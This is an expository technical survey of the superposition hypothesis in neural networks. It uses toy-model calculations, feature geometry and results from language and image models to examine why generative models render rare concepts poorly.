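# Superposition and rare concepts in generative models: what toy models predict and what larger models show

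## What superposition is and what it would mean for a rare concept

A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or a picture, into a list of numbers at every layer. Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer can represent more properties of the input than there are numbers in its list, with some confusion between them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, used the word for the way an image classifier seemed to spread one property over many neurons, which presumably let it fit more properties into the same neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in small networks built for the purpose.

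Generative models, the systems that write text or make images on request, often do badly with things that rarely appear in their training data. The superposition hypothesis offers a possible explanation. If a network's concepts have to share space, a rare concept could easily get a poor share. Whether this accounts for the bad results is an empirical question, and asking it precisely requires some definitions.

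### Features, directions and interference

The numbers in a layer's list are its activations, and their count is the layer's width, written $m$. One can picture the list as an arrow in a space of $m$ dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is in French" or "contains a pay phone". On the usual account every feature $i$ has a feature direction, a vector $w_i$ in that space, and the activations are a weighted sum of these vectors:

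$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the input, and it is zero when the feature is absent. A later part of the network can read feature $i$ by taking the dot product of $h$ with $w_i$. If the directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, this returns $f_i$ exactly, whatever else the input contains. But a space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to each other, so with more than $m$ features, some directions must overlap.

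The smallest interesting case appears in a survey of the field by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Put three directions of length one in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. The dot product of any two is −0.5, so a reading of one feature also picks up −0.5 times each of the others. That unwanted part is interference. Many networks pass their readings through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and this removes some of the damage:

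| Features present, each at strength 1 | Raw readings of the three | Readings after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The plane can represent three features perfectly when only one is present at a time. When two are present, each is read at half strength. When all three are present, their vectors cancel, so no method of reading can distinguish this input from an empty one.

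So the arrangement pays off only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. Write $p$ for a feature's firing probability, the share of inputs that contain it. If two features are independent and each has $p = 0.01$, they coincide in one input out of 10,000, and a network loses little by letting them interfere. (Rarity is separate from importance, which is the weight that the training loss gives to errors on a feature. A feature can be rare and important.)

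A rare feature can still meet interference in many of the inputs where it appears. Suppose its two neighbours in the plane are each present, independently, in 30% of inputs. At least one of them will then be present in about half of the rare feature's appearances, since $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$. The resulting errors add little to the average loss because the feature appears so rarely. This is the intuition behind the remark in the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

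*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by two conditions. Every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must recover each feature to within a chosen tolerance. The second condition is there because overlap alone does not make a code useful. The interesting case is when there are more recoverable features than dimensions.

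### Why so many directions fit

In high-dimensional spaces, overlaps can be far smaller than one half, which makes superposition more than a curiosity. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a simple construction that uses random corners of a cube centred on the origin. Scaled to length one, each corner has $m$ coordinates, each either $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$. The dot product of two corners is then a sum of $m$ terms, each equally likely to be $+1/m$ or $-1/m$. Most of the sum cancels, typically leaving a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{m}$ in size. For a layer 4,096 wide, that is 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 89 degrees.

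Large overlaps are extremely unlikely. The chance that two random corners overlap by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$, so one can draw on the order of $e^{m\varepsilon^2/4}$ corners before any pair is likely to overlap by that much. With $m = 4{,}096$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, this is about $6 \times 10^{17}$ directions, and doubling the width $m$ squares that number.

This does not mean that a layer can use $10^{17}$ features, because interference adds up over all the features active in an input. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) puts the typical interference at about $\sqrt{k/m}$ when $k$ features are active in a layer of width $m$. Fifty active features produce interference of around 0.11 in a layer 4,096 wide and around 0.31 in one 512 wide. The number of features active at once limits a layer much more than the total number of features.

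### Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence

A neuron is one coordinate of the activations. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Superposition is a popular explanation for them, but there are others.

If a layer has two neurons and two features, one along each axis, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes them point along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron then responds to both features, so both neurons look polysemantic. Yet the directions are still perpendicular, and a reading along either one is exact. Shi and colleagues use this example to argue for defining superposition by directions, because rotation doesn't change their dot products. They also cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose from random starting weights in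 layers with enough dimensions for every feature to have its own.

The distinction matters when looking for the cause of a model's mistakes. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text together, starts from the idea that a neuron that fires for both "red" and "square" might lead a model to mistake a red circle for a green square. It compares how much pairs of features share neurons with how often the model's internal representations of them get confused. The comparison is reasonable, but it tests neuron sharing, and two features can share every neuron in a layer without interfering.

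### Rare, minority and badly rendered

A rare concept here is one found in a small share of the training data. Discussions of "underrepresented" concepts conflate this rarity with social identity and with absence from a model's output. A pay phone may be rare in a collection of photographs, though it isn't part of anyone's social identity. A social group can also be common in the training data and still be missing from the output.

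The standard example concerns diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. At each step a network, usually guided by a text prompt, predicts the noise in the current image, and the model subtracts some of it. *RAIGen* (Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for finding suppressed attributes in such models, cites an earlier finding about pictures of teachers. In LAION-5B, a very large public set of captioned images, teachers are almost evenly split between the two genders, but the generated teachers are heavily skewed towards one, so scarcity in the data can't fully explain the skew.

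RAIGen defines a "minority attribute" by the model's output, as one that appears for a given prompt with a probability above zero but close to the lowest of any attribute. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead defines a blindspot as a concept whose share of the generated images differs sharply from its share of the data, in either direction. By this definition, pay phones are not a blindspot for a generator that rarely draws them because they are rare in photographs, but white backgrounds, which are common, would be a blindspot for a generator that never produced them.

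Both definitions concern how often something appears. Whether it looks right when a user asks for it by name is a separate question, and superposition bears most directly on that question, through the firing probability. Superposition makes no direct prediction about social minorities as such.

### Four ways to fail

When a user asks for a rare concept and gets a bad result, at least four things could have gone wrong inside the model, and the image or sentence alone may not be enough to tell which.

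The layer may never have stored the concept, in which case the concept's vector in the picture above has a length of zero or close to it. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained small networks on 10,000 artificial features. They found that narrow layers gave clear directions to some features and almost nothing to the rest, which they call partial representation. Only wider layers reached full representation, with a direction for every feature. Where frequencies differed, the rarest features tended to get a direction last.

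The layer may instead have stored the concept, with the error arising when it is read out. Guo and colleagues attribute the error that remains even under full representation to crosstalk between overlapping directions. This is the failure proposed by the overlap explanation, in which rare concepts come out badly because their directions overlap with those of other concepts. Shi and colleagues work out the case of two features at opposite ends of a single dimension. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are, while a readout with a ReLU approaches perfection as they get sparser. A poor score from a simple linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

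A third possibility is that the network has merged the concept with a related, more common one. The essay on polysemanticity notes that when two features are strongly correlated, a network may use one neuron for a weighted combination of both. If a rare dog breed ends up with practically the same direction as a common one, their overlap is close to 1, and even a better decoder couldn't separate them. A network might produce this extreme overlap even with dimensions to spare, because the two concepts are alike or appear together in the data.

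Finally, the model may have stored the concept but fail to retrieve it in response to the prompt. The best evidence for this comes from language models. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 of them on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it, in both directions. For example, a model might recall that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk club, but fail when asked which band first played there. The strongest models, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without step-by-step reasoning. Obscure facts were encoded only a few percentage points less often than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded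 25 points.

That result is a reason to doubt that a shortage of room explains every failure on rare material. But it concerns facts in text, and a model can complete a sentence correctly from a representation that is too rough to draw a picture from. As remedies, Calderon and colleagues suggest larger models or more data for facts that were never encoded, and changes after the main training run for facts that the model has encoded but can't retrieve.

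### What the overlap explanation predicts

If overlap is what spoils rare concepts, four things should follow:

1. Among concepts that are equally frequent in the data, those with more overlap should come out worse.
2. With the same training data, errors on rare concepts should fall as layers get wider.
3. The errors should resemble the neighbours. A badly drawn rare object should show traces of the particular concepts whose directions overlap with its own.
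4. The errors should grow when those neighbours are active in the same input.

The first prediction needs the condition of equal frequency. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) found that less frequent features had larger overlaps on average in their small networks. Without that condition, overlap would therefore correlate with error even if the harm actually came from having too few examples to learn from.

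The second prediction rests on geometry. The average squared overlap between crowded directions falls as $1/m$, so doubling the width $m$ should halve it. Liu and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the output layers of four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), treating each word or word fragment as a feature. In these models they measured overlaps and overall loss, but not errors on rare words specifically. Even if those errors did fall with width, that would be only modest support for superposition, because wider networks also have more parameters and may perform better for other reasons.

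The third prediction is more distinctive, but it depends on the sign of the overlap. If a rare concept overlaps with a neighbour by +0.3, activating the rare concept also produces a reading of 0.3 for the neighbour, and traces of the neighbour may appear in the image. If the overlap is −0.3, a ReLU would remove the false reading, but when both concepts are present, each weakens the other and both fade, as in the second row of the table.

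The fourth prediction needs a restriction, because interference between concepts that often occur together can be useful. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in chunks of Wikipedia text. The networks gave words that tend to occur together directions that reinforced each other, so the presence of "December" helped the network read "Christmas" correctly. The clearest test is to combine a rare concept with an overlapping neighbour that seldom appears with it in the training data.

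Measuring overlap requires knowing the features' directions. In a toy network, these are the columns of the weight matrix and can be read directly. In a large generator, researchers have to estimate them, often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary with many more entries than the layer has dimensions. Each entry is a candidate feature, and people can guess what it stands for by looking at the images or passages that activate it most strongly. An SAE can split one of the network's features into several entries, so the overlaps computed from it are also estimates.

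## Small trained networks: what happens to one rare feature

The network in which Elhage and colleagues produced superposition is small enough to write out in full. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature, from a random generator. Each number is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise takes a value between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely. The network compresses the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then reconstructs it:

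$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

Column $i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction $w_i$ of feature $i$. The network reads each feature back with a dot product along that same direction, adds a bias $b_i$ (one adjustable number per feature) and applies the ReLU. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance $I_i$:

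$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2$$

If $w_i$ has a length near 1 after training, the network stored feature $i$. If the length is near 0, it didn't.

### Feature benefit and interference

When features are sparse, most inputs that contain anything contain only one feature. With five independent features at $p = 0.05$, about 20% of inputs contain exactly one and only 2% contain more. Elhage and colleagues therefore looked at the part of the loss that comes from inputs with one active feature. For a feature at strength 1, it splits into two sums:

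$$L_1 \approx \sum_i p_i I_i\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert w_i\rVert^2 + b_i)\bigr)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} p_i I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)^2$$

(The original has no factors $p_i$, because all features there were equally frequent. They belong in the sums once frequencies differ.)

The first sum, called the feature benefit, is the loss from reading the active feature too weakly. A feature with no direction incurs all of this loss. The second sum, called interference, is the loss from reading some feature $j$ as present when only $i$ is.

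Without the ReLU, the second sum would contain $(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$, and positive and negative overlaps of the same size would add equally to the loss. The ReLU sets the false readings from negative overlaps to zero, so these overlaps add nothing to the loss when only one feature is present. A slightly negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps by pushing their readings below zero.

The benefit of sharing dimensions depends heavily on the ReLU, as Linda and Phil show in a 2026 post on loss functions for toy models. They considered three features, one present at a time, in a two-dimensional network that reads the features out linearly. The best triangle of directions then has the same squared error as ignoring one feature, 1/3 per input. They found the same tie for four features in three dimensions and expect it to hold generally, though they have no proof. With a ReLU, the triangle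 has zero error in this setting, so sharing is much better than ignoring a feature.

### Dropped, shared or dedicated

In this model, the network can drop a feature, store it along a direction that overlaps with those of other features, or give it a dimension of its own.

All three outcomes appeared when Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features of decreasing importance and two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network represented the four most important ones as two pairs pointing in opposite directions and dropped only the fifth. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

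To measure how much room a single feature gets, they defined its dimensionality:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat w_i$ is $w_i$ scaled to length one. The denominator counts the features that share the direction, each weighted by its squared overlap. A feature with its own dimension has $D = 1$ and a dropped feature has $D = 0$. Each member of an opposite pair has 1/2, each corner of a triangle 2/3 and each corner of a pentagon 2/5. The dimensionalities can't add up to more than $m$, a bound that Shi and colleagues trace to Scherlis and colleagues, who had defined the same quantity under the name "capacity". In the plane, where $m = 2$, the pentagon reaches this bound ($5 \times 2/5 = 2$), and so do two opposite pairs ($4 \times 1/2 = 2$), which leave no dimensionality for a fifth feature.

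Scherlis and colleagues studied a related model with a quadratic activation function. In this model too, important features each get their own dimension, unimportant ones get none, and those in between share. But sharing helps only if the features' values have a kurtosis (a measure of how much a distribution depends on rare large values) above 3. A feature that is either on or off meets this condition if it fires less than about 21% of the time. Every feature in their model has the same variance, so low frequency can put a feature at a disadvantage only through its importance weight.

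The changes between the three outcomes are abrupt. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and varying how sparse both were. Small changes in these settings could switch the second feature from being dropped to sharing the dimension. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that his group had reproduced their diagrams of these outcomes, but that the diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions. The exact boundaries therefore shouldn't be carried over to other networks. Elhage and colleagues also kept both features equally frequent, so their diagrams show what happens when both become rarer together, not when one is rarer than the other.

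### One common and one rare feature in one dimension

The effect of unequal frequencies is easy to work out for two features. The calculation below applies Elhage and colleagues' model, without the bias, to two independent and equally important features, a common one with $p_1 = 0.1$ and a rare one with $p_2 = 0.001$. The calculation itself is not theirs.

Suppose first that the network drops the rare feature. Whenever the feature appears, its reading is zero, so the error is the feature's full strength, $x$. The average of $x^2$ over values between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the loss is $I_2 p_2/3$.

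Now suppose the network stores the two features as opposites, with $W = (1, -1)$. Then $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the two readings are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If only one feature is present, both readings are exact. If both are present, at strengths 0.7 and 0.4 for example, the readings are 0.3 and 0. Each is too low by 0.4, the strength of the weaker feature. When both features are present, the square of the weaker strength averages 1/6, so the loss is $(I_1 + I_2)\,p_1 p_2/6$.

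| Arrangement | Loss at equal importance | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the common feature, drop the rare one | $p_2/3$ | 0.00033 |
| Keep the rare feature, drop the common one | $p_1/3$ | 0.033 |
| Store both as opposites | $p_1 p_2/3$ | 0.000033 |

Sharing costs a tenth as much as dropping the rare feature. More generally, it is the cheaper of the two whenever

$$p_1 < \frac{2 I_2}{I_1 + I_2}$$

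The rare feature's frequency cancels out because the benefit and harm of storing it shrink together, so the network would still gain by storing a feature that appears once in a million inputs. The features' relative importance still matters. With $p_1 = 0.1$, sharing is worse than dropping the rare feature once the common feature is more than 19 times as important. Shi and colleagues consider on-or-off features with equal frequencies, where sharing gives a loss of $2p^2$ and dropping one feature gives a loss of $p$. With unequal frequencies these losses become $2p_1p_2$ and $p_2$, so again only the common feature's frequency matters, and sharing is better when that frequency is below one half.

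But the network misreads the rare feature a hundred times as often per appearance as the common one, because the common feature is present in 10% of the rare one's appearances, while the rare one is present in only 0.1% of the common one's. In about half of those cases, the rare feature is the weaker of the two, and the network reads it as zero. Both features still have a dimensionality of 1/2 and contribute equally to the total loss, so neither measure shows the difference.

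The harm is also limited in this calculation, because the rare feature comes through perfectly in 90% of its appearances. Sharing with a single partner could therefore explain why a rare concept sometimes goes wrong when the partner is also present, but not why one comes out badly nearly every time.

### False activation in a crowded layer

Rarity starts to matter when features can no longer be arranged without positive overlap. One dimension has only two opposite directions, so a third feature would have to overlap positively with one of the first two. Positive overlaps are unavoidable in any layer with many more features than dimensions.

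In the formula for $L_1$, the loss from another feature $i$ falsely activating a rare feature $j$ is proportional to $p_i I_j$, the frequency of the other feature times the importance of the rare one. The benefit of storing the rare feature is proportional to $p_j I_j$. As the feature gets rarer, this benefit shrinks while the loss from false activations stays the same.

Take a feature with $p = 0.001$ and ten neighbours, each present in 1% of inputs and each overlapping with it by 0.2. This is again a fresh calculation, assuming equal importance and no bias. The neighbours' false activations of the rare feature add $10 \times 0.01 \times 0.2^2/3 = 0.0013$ to the loss, while dropping the feature would add $0.001/3 = 0.00033$, so the network would do better without it. If the feature were as frequent as its neighbours, dropping it would add 0.0033, and storing it would lower the loss, even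 counting the false activations it causes in them.

A bias can change this result. If the rare feature's bias is −0.2, no single neighbour can push its reading above zero, and storing it pays after all. The price is a weaker reading. The network now reads the rare feature as 0.3 when its true strength is 0.5, and misses it completely below 0.2. Two neighbours present together can still set it off, so a busier layer needs a stronger bias, and the reading gets weaker still. The toy model therefore allows a second bad outcome for a rare feature besides being dropped, in which the network stores it but registers it only when it is strong. (A longer direction $w_j$ can make up for some of the weakening, but it also makes the overlaps larger.)

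### The fifth feature in a plane

Elhage and colleagues directly tested the effect of one feature's frequency in the smallest case that is crowded in this sense. They trained networks with five equally important features and two dimensions, keeping the firing probability of four features at 0.05 and varying that of the fifth.

When all five features were equally frequent, their directions formed a regular pentagon. As the fifth feature became more frequent than the others, its neighbours gradually moved away from it, and as it became less frequent, they gradually moved closer. But once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, appearing in roughly 2% of inputs, the best arrangement switched to one where the other four features formed two opposite pairs and the fifth was at zero.

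The switch happens because the loss curves of the two arrangements cross. In the pentagon, each feature has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with an overlap of 0.31, so every appearance of a feature falsely activates both neighbours. The two opposite pairs avoid these false activations but lose the fifth feature. For a rigid pentagon without biases, and counting only inputs with one feature present, the fifth feature would have to be at least 94% as frequent as the others for the pentagon to have the lower loss. The trained networks could bend the pentagon and use biases, which lowered that threshold to about 40%.

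Whether the network represents a rare feature depends on how often that feature fires relative to the others. Five features that each fired with a probability of 2% would still fit in the plane as a pentagon. Here the network drops the fifth feature because the other four fire more often, so the extra error a pentagon would cause them adds more to the loss than representing the fifth would remove.

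Training doesn't always find the better arrangement. Elhage and colleagues report that gradient descent, the method that adjusts the weights in small steps, has trouble moving from one arrangement to another. They trained each network several times and kept the version with the lowest loss. In a network trained only once, as large models are, what happens to a borderline feature may depend on the random starting weights as well as the data.

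It would be a mistake to treat the factor of 2.5 as a law. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry in their results seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably in part a quirk of the toy model. They expected superposition to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure about the geometrical findings, which include this threshold. Language models also contain information about people with only modest public profiles, including, as the paper observes, several of its authors, whose names presumably make up less than one in a million of the word fragments in the training text. Common names and topics are thousands of times more frequent. If a factor of 2.5 were enough to exclude a feature from a large model, very little rare knowledge would survive. The order of exclusion seems more reliable than the number, since Guo and colleagues also found that the more frequent features come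 first in much wider layers.

### Unusual variants of a common concept

The features so far have been independent, but real ones aren't. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that tend to appear together. Networks with enough capacity gave these features perpendicular directions. Those with less capacity gave them similar directions, and those with still less merged them.

The merging experiment used six features, grouped into three pairs, and two dimensions. The two members of a pair, $a$ and $b$, were always present or absent together, but their strengths varied independently. When a pair collapsed, the network kept the combination $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and discarded $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. This preserved whether the pair was present and roughly how strong it was, but not how that strength was divided between $a$ and $b$.

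The network loses less by discarding the difference between the two features than by dropping one of them outright. With strengths between 0 and 1, the average square of the kept combination is 7/12 and that of the discarded difference is 1/12. Dropping one feature would lose 1/3, four times as much as discarding the difference.

Such merging was least common among rare features. When the pairs were present in fewer than about 5% of inputs, none of them collapsed, and the six directions formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. One pair collapsed between roughly 5% and 15%, two between 15% and 20%, and all three from about 25%. The network could keep the members of a sparse pair separate because they seldom occur with features from other pairs, but it had to merge them as these co-occurrences became more frequent.

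This suggests that generative models may have more trouble with unusual variants of very common things than with rare things in general. Suppose a concept appears constantly, but in an unusual form only 1% of the time. If a layer stores what the two forms share and loses the difference between them, the output that minimises squared error is their average, which lies only 1% of the way from the usual form to the unusual one. The network would then render the unusual variant as the usual one. This extends the experiment by analogy, because its paired features were equally frequent and always appeared together, whereas a rare variant usually appears instead of the common one. Only experiments on image models can settle whether they blend concepts in this way.

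Elhage and colleagues also trained networks in two dimensions on two pairs of features, where the members of each pair never appeared together. The networks gave the members of each pair opposite directions. This way of sharing a dimension causes the least possible error in training, because the two features interfere only when both are present. But a user of a generator can ask for both at once. If two concepts lie in opposite directions and a prompt calls for both at full strength, they cancel and the network detects neither. The toy model therefore gives a clear reason to expect trouble with rare combinations, even if each concept is common on its own.

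### Rare words that depend on their context

The correlations in these experiments were very simple. Prieto and colleagues, whose networks compressed records of which words appeared in Wikipedia passages, argue that simple correlated pairs give a misleading picture of merging. When features are correlated only in pairs, compression puts both members of a pair in the same position and makes them indistinguishable. When the researchers trained networks on twelve artificial features that followed one another in a cycle, like the months, a narrow layer arranged the features in a circle. Each feature kept its own position, although all of them overlapped with others.

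In their Wikipedia networks, they compared how well the network recovered a word in real passages with how well it recovered the same word alone. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members aren't frequent enough to get nearly independent directions. For these words, the network explained more than half of the variance in real passages and almost none when the word stood alone. In 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the other words helped the network recover it, much as "December" helps with "Christmas".

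The rarer "mbar", an abbreviation for millibars, depended even more on its neighbours. In every test passage where it appeared, words such as "barometric" helped to reconstruct it. A negative bias kept the network from outputting "mbar" in weather passages that lacked it. As a result, the network couldn't recover the word at all in an unusual context. Even "Christmas", which was frequent enough to get a long direction, produced an output of only about 0.2 when it appeared alone, instead of the correct value of 1.

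These words come out worse when their neighbours are absent. A rare concept stored this way would come out well in its usual context but badly when requested alone or in an unexpected context. Someone who tests only typical cases would miss this weakness.

Prieto and colleagues also found that words the network recovered poorly, with less than 30% of their variance explained, still formed sensible clusters. In a layer only 200 wide, many science words were only partly recoverable, yet medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology each had their own region. Prieto and colleagues suggest that the network projects uncommon words onto directions shared among related words. This preserves a word's general topic but not enough detail to recover the word itself. A generator with this problem would probably produce something of the right general kind with the wrong details. Clear clusters are therefore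 poor evidence that a model has learned each concept well.

Frequency affects how wide the layer must be before a group of words stops sharing directions. As Prieto and colleagues widened the layer, the months of the year became nearly perpendicular to each other while the less frequent Roman numerals were still sharing directions. In a network 800 wide, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words to the paper's standard, and another 4,073 could be recovered only with a nonlinear readout. The other 5,400 or so of the 10,000 words were in neither group, presumably because the network did not meet the standard for them.

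Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, strengthens the reliance on context. Giving each of $n$ features its own direction of length one requires squared weights that add up to about $n$, while projecting all of them onto the $m$ strongest patterns in the data requires a total of only $m$. Prieto and colleagues found that clusters persisted at larger widths when they trained with weight decay. They got similar clusters with a different collection of web text and in a small two-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models). However, the task of these networks is still to report which words are present, and they don't fully explain when networks rely on context instead of filtering.

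### How the loss function changes the outcome

All the losses above use squared errors. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested other exponents. Its network had 50 neurons and was trained to output the ReLU of each of 100 input features. Each feature was present in 2% of inputs, with a value between −1 and 1.

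The network computed half of the 100 features perfectly and the other half not at all when it was trained on squared error. Training on the fourth power of the error instead led it to compute all 100 about equally well, with each feature using five to seven neurons and each neuron serving ten to twelve features. The exponents 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 led to the same kind of solution. The standard deviation of the features' errors divided by their mean, a measure of how evenly the errors fell, was 0.999 for squared error and less than 0.05 for every higher exponent tested.

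Nothing in the data distinguished the 50 ignored features from the rest, so the random starting weights presumably determined which features the network ignored. If some features had been rarer than others, one would expect the network to ignore those first.

The difference arises because a higher exponent gives large errors more weight relative to small ones. Ignoring a feature produces a few large errors, while sharing produces many small ones. In the example of the rare feature with ten neighbours, storing it added four times as much loss as dropping it under squared error. With the fourth power and the same data and width, still without a bias, storing it adds $10 \times 0.01 \times 0.2^4/5 = 0.00003$ through false activations, while dropping it adds $0.001/5 = 0.0002$, about six times as much.

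The fourth-power network treated features evenly, but it systematically underestimated its outputs. Every active feature leaks into the outputs of the many inactive ones through the neurons it shares with them, and shrinking all the outputs keeps that leakage small. Each feature therefore reached the output, but at reduced strength. The network was computing with features, which may follow different rules from storing and retrieving them, although the weakening resembles the effect of a negative bias in the storage model.

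Changing which errors count produces an even more extreme result. In *alternative models of superposition*, Roe and Goldstein trained a network with 100 features, two dimensions and no ReLU. The loss measured only the error on one target feature in each input, so false alarms for the other features carried no penalty. Although almost every input also contained weaker traces of other features, the network learned a direction for each of the 100. When given a single feature, it produced its highest output for the correct one in 31 cases. Critics of the post objected that this makes the task unrealistically easy, because a network has to read its features without too many false alarms. But the result confirms that the penalty for false alarms keeps features out of the toy model much more than a lack of room for directions does.

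Large generators use different losses from the toy model's. Language models usually train on cross-entropy, which depends on the probability given to the correct next word fragment and heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Diffusion models usually train on squared error, but measure it on the predicted noise across the whole picture rather than on a list of concepts. A concept's importance, in the toy model's sense, then depends on how much of that prediction it affects. A rare object that fills the frame could affect the training loss more than a common one that takes up a few pixels, so ranking concepts by frequency alone may not give the order in which a generator would drop them.

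## Theory of wide layers: which features are kept

What happens to a feature in a two-dimensional layer depends on a few angles. A layer with a thousand dimensions is in some ways simpler, because each feature overlaps slightly with thousands of others, and their combined interference behaves much like random noise. Guo and colleagues used this approximation to estimate which features a wide layer keeps, and trained networks to check the estimate.

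Their network is the one that Elhage and colleagues introduced, usually with 10,000 features, all equally important. When a feature is present, its strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, so the strength has mean 1 and mean square 4/3. An input contains $E$ of the $n$ features on average, so if all features are equally frequent, each is present with probability $p = E/n$.

### Discarding a feature or paying for crosstalk

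Discarding a feature adds about $4p/3$ to the loss, whatever the width of the layer. The cost of keeping one does depend on the width. Let $v$ be the feature's true strength, or zero if it is absent, and let $s$ be the length of its direction. The network then reads it as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(s^2(v + \eta) + b\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is the crosstalk, the sum of what the other active features contribute to the reading. Guo and colleagues treat it as Gaussian noise with a mean of zero. If the layer keeps all $n$ features, the variance of this noise is

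$$\sigma_\eta^2 = E \cdot \frac{4}{3} \cdot \frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}$$

The three factors are the number of active features, their mean squared strength and the mean squared overlap between two directions. The last factor is the Welch bound, the lowest mean squared overlap that $n$ directions in $m$ dimensions can have. When Guo and colleagues forced all directions to have the same length, training reached this minimum. With many more features than dimensions, the bound is close to $1/m$, which is also the mean squared overlap of random directions.

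For 10,000 features, 50 of them active, in a layer 1,000 wide, the variance is $50 \times 4/3 \times 0.0009 = 0.06$, so the standard deviation is about 0.25, compared with a mean strength of 1.

That much noise would be tolerable if the network only had to read the 50 active features, but it also has to read the other 9,950 as zero, and noise pushes about half of them above zero. Without a negative bias, these false alarms would add about 300 to the squared error of an input, while discarding every feature would give a squared error of only 67. Storing the features is worthwhile only because the bias removes most of the false alarms.

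As in a small layer, the filter also removes weak appearances of real features. Solving Guo and colleagues' equations for this layer gives a cutoff strength of about 0.6. The paper doesn't list this figure or the ones that follow from it. Longer directions partly compensate for the filtering, so the network reads a feature of strength 1 as about 0.6 and one of strength 2 as about 2.1, give or take 0.4 from crosstalk. The average loss per appearance, including false alarms, is about 0.21, compared with 1.33 for a discarded feature.

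If a prompt that names a concept activates its feature strongly, the filter should have little adverse effect on a plain request. Crosstalk in a layer like this one would make the result somewhat unreliable, but it wouldn't explain why a concept fails nearly every time.

### The critical width

Every additional feature brings its own errors and also increases the crosstalk on all the features already there. In the limit of a wide layer and sparse features, Guo and colleagues' approximation for the total squared error with $r$ features kept is

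$$\frac{2}{3}\,\frac{p^2 r^2}{m}\,\ln\frac{1}{p} \;+\; \frac{4}{3}\,p\,(n-r)$$

The first term is the error on the features that the layer keeps, and the second is the error on those that it drops. The total is lowest at $r = m/(p \ln(1/p))$, or at $r = n$ if that is smaller. The layer keeps everything once its width reaches the critical width

$$m^* \approx E \ln\frac{n}{E}$$

The constant in front of the formula depends on the spread of the strengths, and is 1 for strengths between 0 and 2. With 10,000 features and 50 active, the formula gives a critical width of 265. The trained networks were in full representation at a width of 350, so the estimate is a little low but about the right size.

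Because the first term contains $r^2$, the critical width is twice the width at which a feature's own error would be the same whether it was kept or dropped. At that smaller width, keeping an extra feature would still increase the error on the others.

Well below the critical width, the loss comes mostly from dropped features. It is roughly proportional to the number of active features, $E$, and falls slowly as the layer widens and represents more features. Above the critical width, the loss is about $\frac{2E^2}{3nm}\ln\frac{n}{E}$, so doubling the width halves the loss and doubling $E$ roughly quadruples it.

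Below the critical width, the networks dropped some features even when all had the same frequency and importance. Every direction started with length 1, and training shrank some of them almost to zero. Which ones shrank presumably depended on the random initialization.

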